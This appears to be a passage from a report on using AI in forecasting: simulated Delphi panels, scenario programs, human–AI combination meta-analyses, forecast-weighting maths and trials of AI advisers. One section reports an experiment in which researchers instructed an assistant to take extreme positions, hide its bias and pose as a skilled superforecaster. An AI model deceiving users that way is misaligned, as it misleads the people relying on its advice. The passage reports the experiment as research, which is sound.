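AI is well suited to collecting the past cases used to calculate a base rate. It can also suggest which are comparable, but an expert should check its suggestions.

AI forecasters do not always make good use of base rates. In the test by Bosse and colleagues, 29% of the events happened, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%. When a question asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, the answer was almost always "no". An official who had seen many such plans run late might have known this, and so might an AI that had counted how often they did.

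Missing data are harder for an AI to deal with, since it works mainly from what others have recorded. The World Economic Forum and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed 167 specialists in long-term planning from 55 countries. According to the Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025), respondents worried that English-language and Western sources dominate AI output and can hide early signs of change elsewhere. An AI with a list of the districts that should report can notice when one stops, but someone with local contacts usually has to find out why.

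### AI in expert panels

Many agencies collect expert estimates with the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Each expert independently gives estimates and reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers in one or more further rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague, but three rounds typically take three to four months.

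Lorenz and Fritz replaced everyone in this process with AI. They gave five copies of a language model different professional roles and made another copy the facilitator. They tested these panels on questions with known answers about how often AI agents succeed at security tasks. The panels built on two leading models of 2025 had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, while guessing the other agents' average success rate gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

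They also repeated three human studies whose questions have no known answers. In one study, two human panels estimated the chance that an attacker with AI help would succeed in developing malware. Their estimates differed by 16.6 points on average, while those of a panel using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel's by only 5.0. Agreement was worse on distant or open-ended questions. For sea-level rise from melting ice by 2050 under high warming, the AI panels' middle estimates were about 65 mm and the human experts' was 120 mm.

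The AI version of the sea-level study took 24 minutes and cost $17 with GPT-5.1. An agency could therefore repeat a panel whenever new evidence arrives, which it could rarely afford to do with people. However, the opinions of five AI experts are not independent. In one of the repeated studies, first estimates from the same model playing different roles were only 2.4 points apart, and the gap narrowed to 0.5 after the facilitator's summary. Different models given the same role were 4.8 points apart at first and 4.4 after the summary. Using several models therefore adds more variety than giving one model more roles.

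The summary can also lead a panellist to abandon a correct answer. In the ransom study, one AI panellist understood the question as intended and estimated $575,000, but cut its estimate to $275,000 after learning that the others' estimates were much lower. Staff should keep the first-round answers and look into outliers before the panel converges. Consensus among AI panellists is weak evidence in any case. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, a pilot study in pathology, found that older language models reached consensus on more of its 180 questions than human experts had.

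Other researchers have kept the human panel and given AI a smaller part. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, asked six senior sleep specialists and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge 20 statements about treating insomnia. Gemini agreed with the majority on all but one, where it endorsed a class of drugs because they work in the short term, while the specialists were cautious because long-term data were lacking. The specialists' explanations also drew on their experience with patients, what is practical and how treatment should change over time, which Gemini's did not. One person classified all the explanations, and the model is now old, but the result suggests that an agency should read experts' reasons even when their ratings match the AI's.

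AI can also edit the statements that a panel votes on. Nello, Tedone and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*. They randomly divided 50 panellists into two groups, which rated the same 28 statements about RNA medicines. People revised the statements that fell short of 75% agreement in the first group. For the second group, an AI drafted the revisions and two researchers checked them. The success rates on the second vote were almost equal, with 6 of the 8 statements revised by people passing and 11 of the 15 revised with AI. But a statement can win agreement by becoming vaguer, and the study did not test whether the revised statements were more accurate.

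### Building scenarios and weighing values

A scenario describes how the present could develop into a particular future. An organisation can use it to prepare for that future without treating it as likely. The OECD and World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) reports that 63% of surveyed specialists who work with AI use it to develop scenarios. Expert workshops usually produce only three to five scenarios, which tend to reflect what is familiar to the participants.

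*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that searches more systematically. An analyst specifies the actors, what they want and which events can follow from which conditions. The program then finds every outcome that a limited number of events can produce. Starting from relations among six countries in January 2021 and allowing five events, it produced eight scenarios, with wars between five of the 15 possible pairs of countries. By January 2026, three of those five pairs were at war, and none of the other ten were. The match is impressive, but the researchers published it after the wars had begun, and hindsight may have influenced their rules. In a second test, on shipping, the program's scenarios included the blocking of the Suez Canal in 2021 but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

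An agency that only orders a set of scenarios from an AI may lose much of the benefit of a scenario exercise. The columnist Tim Harford (2026) argues in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that these exercises are valuable partly because they make experts and decision-makers think about the unexpected together. It is therefore better for AI to supply more scenarios than a workshop would invent, and for the people who will have to respond to events to question and revise those scenarios.

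When values are at stake, AI can work out the consequences of each option and point out where officials' stated priorities conflict, but the choice should stay with people accountable to those affected. Officials also need to look for value choices in steps that seem factual, such as deciding to forecast deaths but not lost schooling.

### The dispute over tacit judgement

Tacit judgement is the sense of how things usually go that people acquire from experience and find hard to explain. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, wrote in Telling the Future in August 2026 that AI's lack of it is a less serious weakness than he once thought. He argued that people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, and that an AI can do the analysis. He estimated that an AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's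 system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's electoral board.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) argues that a language model draws on millions of comparable cases, far more than any person can experience. The drawback is that a model's errors are systematic, whereas people's errors vary from person to person.

Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that public tests leave out the work of formulating the right questions. The piece also quotes Warren Hatch, who expects people to keep an advantage where data are sparse and conditions are changing, because machines are "backward looking by definition".

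Both sides have a commercial interest, and each is right about part of the problem. Human experience also comes from the past, so Hatch's argument counts against experts too. A person on the spot may have newer information, but the AI can use it as soon as someone writes it down. Good Judgment has a stronger case on framing, because although AI can now word questions well, the people facing a decision know best what they need to find out. De Neufville's argument covers judgement that stands in for analysis, but not judgement based on things nobody has recorded, such as a nurse's impression that patients are arriving sicker than last month.

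An agency can test whether its experts contribute more than the information they can write down. It asks them to write down everything they know that bears on a set of questions, gives their notes to the AI, and compares the experts' forecasts with the AI's once the outcomes are known. If the AI does as well as the experts, their main contribution is information, and they should spend their time gathering it. If the experts still do better, they probably know something they can't put into words and should keep making estimates.

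### A worked example: cholera cases

Suppose that on 1 March a health ministry asks whether cholera cases in Oruma will exceed 10,000 by 30 June. The region and all its figures are invented.

Officials choose 10,000 because the region's treatment supplies would run out at about that number. An AI then looks for ambiguities, such as whether the count starts on 1 January or with the first case of the outbreak, and whether it includes suspected cases or only laboratory-confirmed ones. Patients use up supplies whether or not a laboratory has tested them, so officials decide to include suspected cases. They start the count on 1 January and name the ministry bulletin that will settle the answer.

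The AI collects bulletins, rainfall records and accounts of earlier outbreaks. It finds 4,000 cases so far, including 300 in the latest week. A little over 17 weeks remain. If the weekly figure stays at 300, the total will reach about 9,200, and the answer will be "no".

A health officer in Oruma knows that the latest figure is low because two treatment centres have stopped reporting while their clerks are on strike. These centres normally account for a fifth of the region's cases, so the true weekly figure is closer to 300/0.8 = 375. If reporting resumes at once and the weekly figure stays at that level, the total will reach about 10,500, and the answer will be "yes". The officer adds this to a briefing that both the experts and the AI receive.

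Outbreaks rarely stay level for four months, so the ministry also needs a base rate. The AI finds 12 past outbreaks that had reached a similar size by the same point in the season. Four of them (33%) went on to exceed 10,000 cases. An epidemiologist excludes outbreaks in which mass vaccination had already begun, because Oruma has no vaccine. She sets this rule before she sees how the outbreaks ended, so that she can't choose cases to suit her view. The rule removes three outbreaks, none of which exceeded 10,000 cases, and the base rate rises to 4 in 9 (44%).

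A disease model can provide another estimate. *Developing cholera outbreak forecasting through qualitative dynamics* (2025) combined equations for the spread of cholera with machine learning to forecast cases in Malawi, and warned that the small number of recorded cases could limit accuracy. The ministry gives the output of a similar model to everyone as one more piece of evidence. Three epidemiologists and an AI forecaster then record their probabilities and reasons separately. If their probabilities are far apart, staff first check whether everyone understood the question the same way.

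The AI also drafts scenarios in which cases rise quickly, such as a flood that contaminates the wells. The health officer removes one that depends on traffic over a bridge that collapsed last year. The ministry uses the remaining scenarios to decide what to watch for.

The ministry could move supplies to Oruma from a neighbouring region, which would then run short if cholera spread there. The AI and the epidemiologists can estimate how many people would fall ill in each region. Ministers must decide how much risk to impose on one population to protect the other.

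Staff can use each weekly bulletin to catch mistakes. At 375 cases a week, the total should be close to 5,700 by the end of March. If it is far from that, they can look for the reason and revise the forecast in April, while there is still time to move supplies.

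## When a combination beats the better of the two

In the cholera example, the ministry had several probabilities for the same question, one from an AI and the rest from epidemiologists. It could follow the forecaster with the best record or combine the probabilities. Experiments have found that, on average, people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. A combination can still do better, because even a weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one's forecast if its opinion gets the right weight.

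### The evidence from 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It puts their results on one scale and averages them. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. Many tested several versions of a task, which gave 370 comparisons in all.

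The scale was Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation:

g ≈ (combination's average − better party's average) / standard deviation

The full formula also includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. Suppose the better party averages 75% accuracy and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points. A g of −0.23 then means the combination averages 72.7%. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

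The average result was −0.23, with a margin of error from −0.39 to −0.07. Compared with people alone, the combinations did better, with a g of 0.64. The AI was therefore useful to the people, but leaving the task to the stronger party would have given more accurate results. The losses were not universal:

| Comparisons included | g against the better party |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks (choosing among fixed options) | −0.27 |
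| Creation tasks (producing text, images or other open-ended content) | +0.19 |
| People more accurate than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI more accurate than people | −0.54 |

The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, because only 34 comparisons involved them. Forecasting is closer to a decision task, while drafting scenarios is closer to a creation task.

Two tasks from one experiment illustrate the last two rows. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%, worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Thomas Malone explains the difference by saying that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

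In more than 95% of the AI systems studied, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task. The results are therefore good evidence about AI as an adviser, but they provide little evidence about averaging separate forecasts by a fixed rule. They also varied enormously, and about 98% of the variation reflected something other than sampling error. Vaccaro and colleagues note that keeping people involved may be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very damaging errors, even when the AI is more accurate overall.

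### Experiments with newer AI

Most of these experiments predate modern language models, and early signs suggested that the losses might be disappearing. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no clear effect in either direction.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier review for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the figures. By October 2026 the new review included 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35). Without eight outlying experiments, the second figure was −0.20. The margins of error are wide, so it isn't clear whether combinations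 have got better or worse since the first review.

Only 54 of the roughly 450 experiments tested the AI alone, so most of this research cannot show whether the people added anything. The review also included only peer-reviewed work, and peer review takes time, so the AI systems in it are probably well behind those of late 2026.

Experiments that divided the task between people and AI had better results than those that did not. This is weak evidence for assigning each step to whichever does it better. The researchers compared many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

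### Why a weaker forecaster can still help

Tiwari and colleagues distinguish between whether a second forecaster should replace the first and whether it can improve the first. The answer to the latter follows from the definition of the Brier score.

Let e be the first forecaster's error, which is the stated probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). Let d be the second forecast minus the first. If an AI gives a 60% chance to an event that does not happen, and an expert gives it 50%, then e is 0.6 and d is −0.1. A pool that gives the expert a weight of w moves the AI's forecast by wd, so the pool's error is e + wd. Squaring this and averaging over many questions gives the pool's Brier score, where E[ ] stands for the average:

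Pooled score = E[e²] + 2wE[de] + w²E[d²]

The first term is the AI's own score. The middle term is negative if the expert tends to be lower than the AI when the AI is too high, and higher when it is too low. The last term is the cost of moving the forecast. For small weights this cost is tiny, because w² is much smaller than w, so a small move in the right direction always helps. The best weight on the expert is

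w = −E[de] / E[d²]

and it improves on the AI's score by

Gain = E[de]² / E[d²]

Neither formula requires the expert to be more accurate than the AI. Suppose the AI scores 0.075, E[d²] is 0.04 and E[de] is −0.008. The expert alone (w = 1) scores 0.075 − 0.016 + 0.04 = 0.099, which is about a third worse. But the best weight on the expert is 0.008/0.04 = 0.2, and with that weight the pool scores 0.075 − 0.0032 + 0.0016 = 0.0734, slightly better than the AI alone. In a test on 4,974 past questions, Tiwari and colleagues likewise found that language models could improve forecasts that were more accurate than their own.

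Suppose that 0.067 of each score comes from chance events that neither the AI nor the expert could have foreseen. The AI's own mistakes add 0.008, the expert's add 0.032, and the two sets of mistakes are unrelated. Pooling leaves the chance part unchanged but, with weights of 0.8 on the AI and 0.2 on the expert, multiplies the AI's part by 0.8² and the expert's by 0.2². The pool therefore scores 0.067 + 0.0051 + 0.0013 = 0.0734. The gain of 0.0016 is only about 2% of the AI's total score of 0.075, but it is a fifth of the 0.008 that the AI could have avoided.

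The weight matters a great deal:

| Weight on the expert | Brier score of the pool |
|---|---|
| 0 (AI alone) | 0.0750 |
| 0.2 | 0.0734 |
| 0.4 | 0.0750 |
| 0.5 | 0.0770 |
| 0.7 | 0.0834 |
| 1 (expert alone) | 0.0990 |

Giving the expert's forecast any weight between 0 and 0.4 improves on the AI alone. A simple average does not, although it is much better than the expert alone. The simple average is still useful when nobody knows which forecaster is better. Choosing one at random would score 0.087 on average (lower is better), while the simple average scores 0.077 whichever forecaster is better. The experiments identified the better forecaster after the fact, but an agency often has to choose without knowing.

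### How different the errors must be

The expert can help only if the two forecasters' errors are different enough. Error correlation measures how far they are wrong on the same questions in the same direction. The expert's error is e + d, so the correlation is

r = E[e(e + d)] / √(AI's score × expert's score)

This treats an error of zero as the reference point, so it matches the ordinary correlation when neither forecaster is too high or too low on average. The expert deserves a positive weight only if E[de] is negative, which is the same as saying

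r < √(AI's score / expert's score)

The right-hand side is the ratio of the two root-mean-square errors, which are the square roots of the Brier scores. In the example it is √(0.075/0.099), or about 0.87. The correlation is 0.067/√(0.075 × 0.099), or about 0.78, which is below that ratio, so the expert helps.

Forecasts of yes-or-no events tend to have correlated errors even when the forecasters think quite differently, so a correlation of 0.78 is less unusual than it sounds. If two people both give a 30% chance to an event that happens, both are 70 points too low, however they arrived at the figure. The correlation exceeds the 0.78 limit when the expert repeats the AI's mistakes and adds others. This could happen if the expert has already seen the AI's forecast, or if both trusted the same false report.

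For two equally accurate forecasters, the limit is 1, so averaging them helps unless their errors are identical. If the expert in the example also scored 0.075 and the correlation stayed at 0.78, a simple average would score about 0.067. That gain is five times as large as the one from the weaker expert in the original example. An expert who scores 0.20, not much better than always saying 50%, would add very little. Even if this expert's mistakes had nothing to do with the AI's, the best weight for the expert would be about 0.06 and the gain less than 0.0005, which is too small to notice. Giving the expert slightly too much weight would turn that gain into a loss.

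People and AI seem to make different mistakes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, compared how people and image-recognition programs labelled 4,800 distorted pictures. They estimated that confidence in each label had a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a program, and about 0.7 between two people. Because these figures describe confidence, they aren't directly comparable with the 0.87 above, but they suggest that a program is a more independent second opinion than another person.

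Medicine provides a more realistic case. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on 2,133 written case reports, asking each for its five most likely diagnoses. Four of the models were more accurate than the average physician. Yet when a model's list left out the correct diagnosis, an individual physician had named it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. Adding even one physician's answers to a model's therefore improved accuracy. The models, which included GPT-4, are now old, and newer ones probably miss fewer diagnoses that a physician would catch.

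The size of the skill gap also matters. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) had neuroscientists and language models guess which of two summaries gave a study's real results. The models were slightly better than the neuroscientists, but adding a person improved every team of models. The researchers chose models with only a modest lead because adding a person cannot improve on a model that is never wrong.

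These results may not carry over to wars and famines. Another physician could often have spotted a missed diagnosis, but much of the error in a conflict forecast comes from events nobody could have foreseen. An analyst and an AI may also have read much of the same news. An agency can check by calculating the correlation between their errors in its own trial, which already gives it both forecasts and the outcome for every question.

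### Why experiments often miss the gain

People in experiments have to decide how much to trust an AI without knowing the best weight. Suppose someone always gives their own opinion a weight of 0.7 and the AI's 0.3. If this person is the stronger forecaster in the example, the combination scores 0.0738, better than either alone. If the person is the weaker one, it scores 0.0834, better than the person but worse than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern, with gains when people were better and losses when the AI was. A habit of favouring one's own opinion could therefore explain their result, even if people who outperform the AI are no better at judging when to trust it.

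There is some evidence that experts have this habit. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also failed to account for the overlap between the AI's information and their own, an error known as correlation neglect.

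Correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent, makes people too confident. Suppose the base rate of an event is 50%, and an analyst and an AI each arrive at 70%. If they used separate evidence, the analyst should move to about 84%, because each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, giving odds of 49 to 9. If both relied on the same report, the AI's agreement adds nothing and the answer is still 70%. An analyst who doesn't ask where the AI got its figure may give 84% in both cases. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that this mistake can make a person's decisions worse with useful information from an AI than without it.

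A fixed weight is also only part of what a combination could achieve. Someone who knew when the AI was wrong could ignore it in just those cases. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out what this requires for yes-or-no judgements. Assume that the final answer is the shared one whenever the person and the AI agree. Only disagreements can then make a difference:

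Combination's accuracy − AI's accuracy = share of cases where the person rightly rejects the AI's answer − share where the person wrongly rejects it

A combination beats the AI alone only if people are right more than half the time when they reject the AI's answer, and it beats the people alone only if the AI is right more than half the time when they switch from their own answer to the AI's.

Campagner and colleagues checked this against seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. In three of them, the combination beat both the clinicians alone and the AI alone. In one of these, endoscopists assessed video clips of the bowel. When they disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer, they were right 954 times and wrong 251. When they switched to the AI's answer, they were right 827 times and wrong 540. Their accuracy rose from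 77% to 80%, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

In the other four studies, the AI alone was more accurate than either the clinicians or the combination. The researchers call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But the clinicians seem to have been willing to disagree with the AI, and often did so when it was right. By the researchers' own counts, they rejected the AI's answer 1,339 times when it was correct and 1,019 times when it was wrong across the four studies, but gave up a correct answer for a wrong one only 169 times. Having to commit to a diagnosis first may have made them reluctant to change it. The AI was also simulated in all four, so clinicians might behave differently with a real system.

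An AI's stated confidence could help people decide when to rely on it, if that confidence is informative. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment with AI advisers that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the confidence separated them, the more often people working with the AI were more accurate than either they or the AI alone.

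Confidence does not always show whether the AI or the people are right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people recruited online, on tasks such as answering science questions and detecting deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the majority of the people who answered were right on 49.9%. On 8.9% of questions the AI was wrong and the people were right, so always choosing the correct side would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The best rule tested, which used the confidence of both sides to choose between them, reached only 69.3%. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so the rule could not find the questions on which people would have helped. The participants were not experts. Experts might have been right more often where the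 AI failed, and might have judged better when they were right.

People might learn when to trust an AI if they were told how each case turned out, but most experiments do not tell them. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis had given participants the correct answers as they went along. Compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, combinations had a g of 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. The gap was wider when the AI explained its advice, with a g of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. A plausible reason is that people can learn which explanations to believe only by seeing which ones turn out to be right. The evidence is tentative, since most of these estimates could be zero and no study had assigned feedback at random. Such feedback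 would also be much harder to provide for famine warnings than for laboratory tasks.

Finally, the gain may be too small for an experiment to detect. Xu and colleagues estimated that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an improvement as small as the one they observed. The gain of 0.0016 in the worked example would also be hard to detect. If the difference between the pool's squared error and the AI's has a standard deviation of 0.02, it takes 625 questions to shrink the margin of error to the size of the gain. An agency with a hundred scored questions can't estimate the best weight precisely either. Equal weights are a sensible starting point if its experts and its AI scored about the same, but if one was clearly better, the other should get much less than half the weight.

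## Giving experts an AI adviser

The most common way to combine people and AI is to have an expert consult the AI and then issue a forecast, which may or may not follow the AI's suggestion. Most of the experiments in the first meta-analysis tested this arrangement. It fits easily into an existing institution because the same person remains responsible for the forecast. Its weakness is that the expert has to decide how much weight to give the AI's suggestion on each question.

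### The steps and the weight of advice

The expert first studies the question and writes down a forecast. They then consult the AI by reading a prepared report or asking it questions. The AI may supply evidence, such as news reports and similar past cases, or an estimate, such as a probability of 60%, or both. Finally, the expert decides how much to revise the first forecast and issues the result. An expert can skip the first forecast to save time, but then nobody can tell afterwards what difference the AI made.

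Weight of advice measures that difference. It is the share of the distance to the advice that the person moves:

Weight of advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (advice − first forecast)

Suppose an epidemiologist first forecasts a 40% chance that cholera cases in Oruma will exceed 10,000. The AI forecasts 60%, and she settles on 45%. She has moved 5 of the 20 percentage points between her forecast and the AI's, so her weight of advice is 0.25. It would be 0 if she had ignored the AI and 1 if she had adopted its forecast. The measure is erratic when the advice is close to the first forecast. If the AI had forecast 42% and she had still moved to 45%, her weight of advice would be 2.5.

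How much weight experts should give the AI's advice depends on how accurate they and the AI are, so more weight is not always better. If the AI is more accurate than the experts but they give its advice too little weight, every expert's forecasts can improve and the agency's forecasts can still be worse than the AI's own.

### How people weigh several advisers

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) measured these weights in an online game that 69 people played as part of a university course. Players acted as city managers. In each round they read a card about a municipal task, such as forecasting how many applications a grant programme would receive, and entered a number. They then saw advice and could change their number. The advice was labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but the researchers had fixed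 all the figures in advance.

When players saw one adviser at a time, they gave an estimated weight of 0.65 to the city's AI and 0.55 to both the personal AI and the human expert. These figures come from fitting one weight to all the rounds with that adviser, which gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the player's first forecast. Averaging the individual weights of advice instead put the human expert first at 0.44, followed by the personal AI at 0.41 and the city's AI at 0.38. The differences between advisers were within the margin of error on both measures, so the game provides no evidence that people prefer AI advice to human advice, or the reverse.

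The difference between the two measures is more informative. Suppose someone moves 1 point when the advice is 10 points away, and 40 points when it is 50 points away. The average weight is 0.45, but the fitted weight is 0.77 because the larger move counts for more. The fitted weights were higher for all three advisers, so players must have moved proportionally further when the advice was far from their own number. That is sensible if the player has misread the task, but a large gap between the advice and the player's number can also mean that the adviser has misread it.

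When players saw both AIs' forecasts, they gave their own forecast a weight of 0.35, the city's AI 0.37 and the personal AI 0.28. They had also given their own forecast 0.35 when they saw only the city's AI. Adding the personal AI therefore seems to have reduced the weight players gave the city's AI but not the weight they gave their own forecast. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and all players did them in the same order.

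Analysts can do what these players did and ask their own chatbot for a second opinion on the agency's AI. Liu and Sinchaisri tested whether the agency's system could cancel out the chatbot's errors. If the true answer is 500 and the personal AI says 560, the city's AI says 440, and the average of the two is exactly right. But players also give weight to their own forecast. With the weights above, a player who started at 600 would finish about 30 too high:

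0.35 × 600 + 0.37 × 440 + 0.28 × 560 ≈ 530

The average error was 24.9 with the cancelling advice and 30.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The method also required the researchers to know the answer beforehand. An agency would do better to ask its experts which other AI they had consulted, because using some version of this method would mean giving them figures that nobody believed.

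Some players did not want the extra advice enough to work for it. In ten rounds, they could see the personal AI's figure only by typing a code within a time limit. With a four-character code, they did not try in nearly half the rounds. With ten characters and eight seconds, they got the advice in only 20% of rounds, and in most of the others they either tried and failed or did not try. Twenty of the 69 players never got it.

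### An early trial with a deliberately bad assistant

The game shows how people use advice, but its advice did not come from a real AI. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested real AI assistants on 21 November 2023. They recruited 1,152 people online and analysed the answers of 991, excluding those who failed an attention check or did not use their assistant. Participants forecast six quantities for the end of December. They had to send the assistant at least one message but could otherwise use it as much as they liked.

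The researchers assigned the three assistants at random. Two ran on GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, without internet access. The researchers told one to reason like a superforecaster, starting from base rates, weighing the evidence on both sides and often giving a range. They told the other, which they call noisy, to ignore base rates, take an extreme position and express no doubt. Its full instructions, which Schoenegger and colleagues printed in an early version of the paper, also included hiding its bias and posing as a superforecaster with a good record. The control group used DaVinci-003, an older, weaker model told not to give forecasts.

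Both GPT-4-Turbo assistants improved people's forecasts. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.64 with the noisy one, in units that make the six questions comparable. The researchers report these as accuracy gains of 24% and 28%. The difference between the two assistants could be due to chance. The table shows the error of each assistant's own forecast when the researchers asked it directly, and then the average error of the people in each group.

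| Quantity | Superforecasting assistant's own forecast | Noisy assistant's own forecast | Control group's error | Error with superforecasting assistant | Error with noisy assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
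| Commercial flights worldwide | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI research papers | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The results change if the Bitcoin question is left out. The question was about the currency's hash rate, which is the computing power devoted to running it, but some participants appear to have entered the price of a bitcoin instead. People with the noisy assistant were at most half as likely to give a figure that could have been the price, and their group's median answer was about 100,000 times as high. The researchers are not sure why. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant raised accuracy by 41% and the noisy one by 29%. The researchers had not planned to exclude the question, so the trial is only tentative evidence that the superforecasting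 assistant was more useful than the noisy one.

The noisy assistant still helped when the Bitcoin question is excluded. One likely reason is that many participants had little idea how large the quantities were. Someone whose guess about the number of flights worldwide might be wrong by a factor of ten gains a lot from a figure that is 46% too high. The noisy assistant was of little use for migrant arrivals, where its forecast was nearly six times the true number, and people who used it for the rouble did worse than the control group. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest another reason for its success, that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model makes people think harder.

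The trial cannot separate these explanations, because the control group's model was weaker and also did not give numbers. It does show that people can forecast better with an AI without this proving that the AI itself forecasts well, so an agency has to score the AI's own forecasts separately.

An expert who already knows roughly how many flights there are may gain much less. The researchers found no difference in benefit between more and less skilled participants, but they had sorted them with a very short test. No group worked without AI, so the researchers could not rule out that the weak assistant had made the control group worse, though they thought this unlikely. They also did not score the AI alone on the same scale, so the trial cannot show complementarity.

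The noisy assistant made individuals more accurate, but it made their group's median forecast less accurate when the Bitcoin question was excluded. Without that question, the median forecast had an average error of 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.28 with the noisy one. A plausible reason is that mistakes in the control group went in both directions and partly cancelled out, while the noisy assistant's own forecasts were all too high. With the Bitcoin question included, the noisy assistant's group had the best median of the three, so this result is fragile too.

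### Three styles of using an AI

Averages can hide large differences between people. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study of 78 students and other adults in Berkeley, California, who worked in teams of three. Twelve teams had no AI, and 14 each had one of four language models, ranging from small open models to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each team discussed ten questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and each member entered their own probabilities. Ming excluded one person with an impossible score.

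Ming then sorted the 42 people with AI into three groups by how they had used it. "Automators" adopted the model's answer with little reasoning of their own. "Validators" used the model to check a guess they had already made. "Cyborgs" went back and forth with it, thinking about what might make the forecast wrong while the model processed the data. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always forecasting 50% would score 25.

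| Forecaster | Number of people | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

Overall, the people with AI averaged about 13.6, only slightly better than people without it and far worse than the AI alone. The Cyborgs did better than all four models, but that doesn't necessarily mean an agency should train its experts to work as they did.

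The pilot cannot justify that conclusion, because Ming did not assign anyone to a style. The Cyborgs were also more curious than the other AI users, better at taking another person's perspective, and more willing to admit they might be wrong (intellectual humility). Among people without AI, those who scored higher on intellectual humility made much smaller errors (a correlation of −0.66), so the Cyborgs might have forecast well however they used the AI. Nine people could also have come from as few as three teams, whose members had discussed the same ten questions, so one persuasive teammate or an easy set of questions could have had a large effect.

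It is also unclear why the Automators' error was almost twice as large as the model's, since people who copied the model should have scored about the same. They may have copied less faithfully than the label suggests, or asked for forecasts in a way that produced worse answers. Ming describes the findings as preliminary and plans a larger trial that will assign styles where possible.

A further 30 people used an assistant that withheld answers and asked questions to prompt their reasoning. Nine of them (30%) became Cyborgs, compared with nine of 42 (21%) in the main study, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who would otherwise have copied the AI's answer scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI. Users rated their satisfaction with the assistant at 1 or 2 out of 10. Withholding the AI's answer may make people think, but on this evidence its main effect was that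 they missed out on a good forecast.

### Whether to show evidence, an estimate or both

The most direct comparison comes from a fact-checking study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Online workers judged whether sentences written by an AI were accurate. The study focused on 280 sentences for which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. One group worked without help, while nine others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

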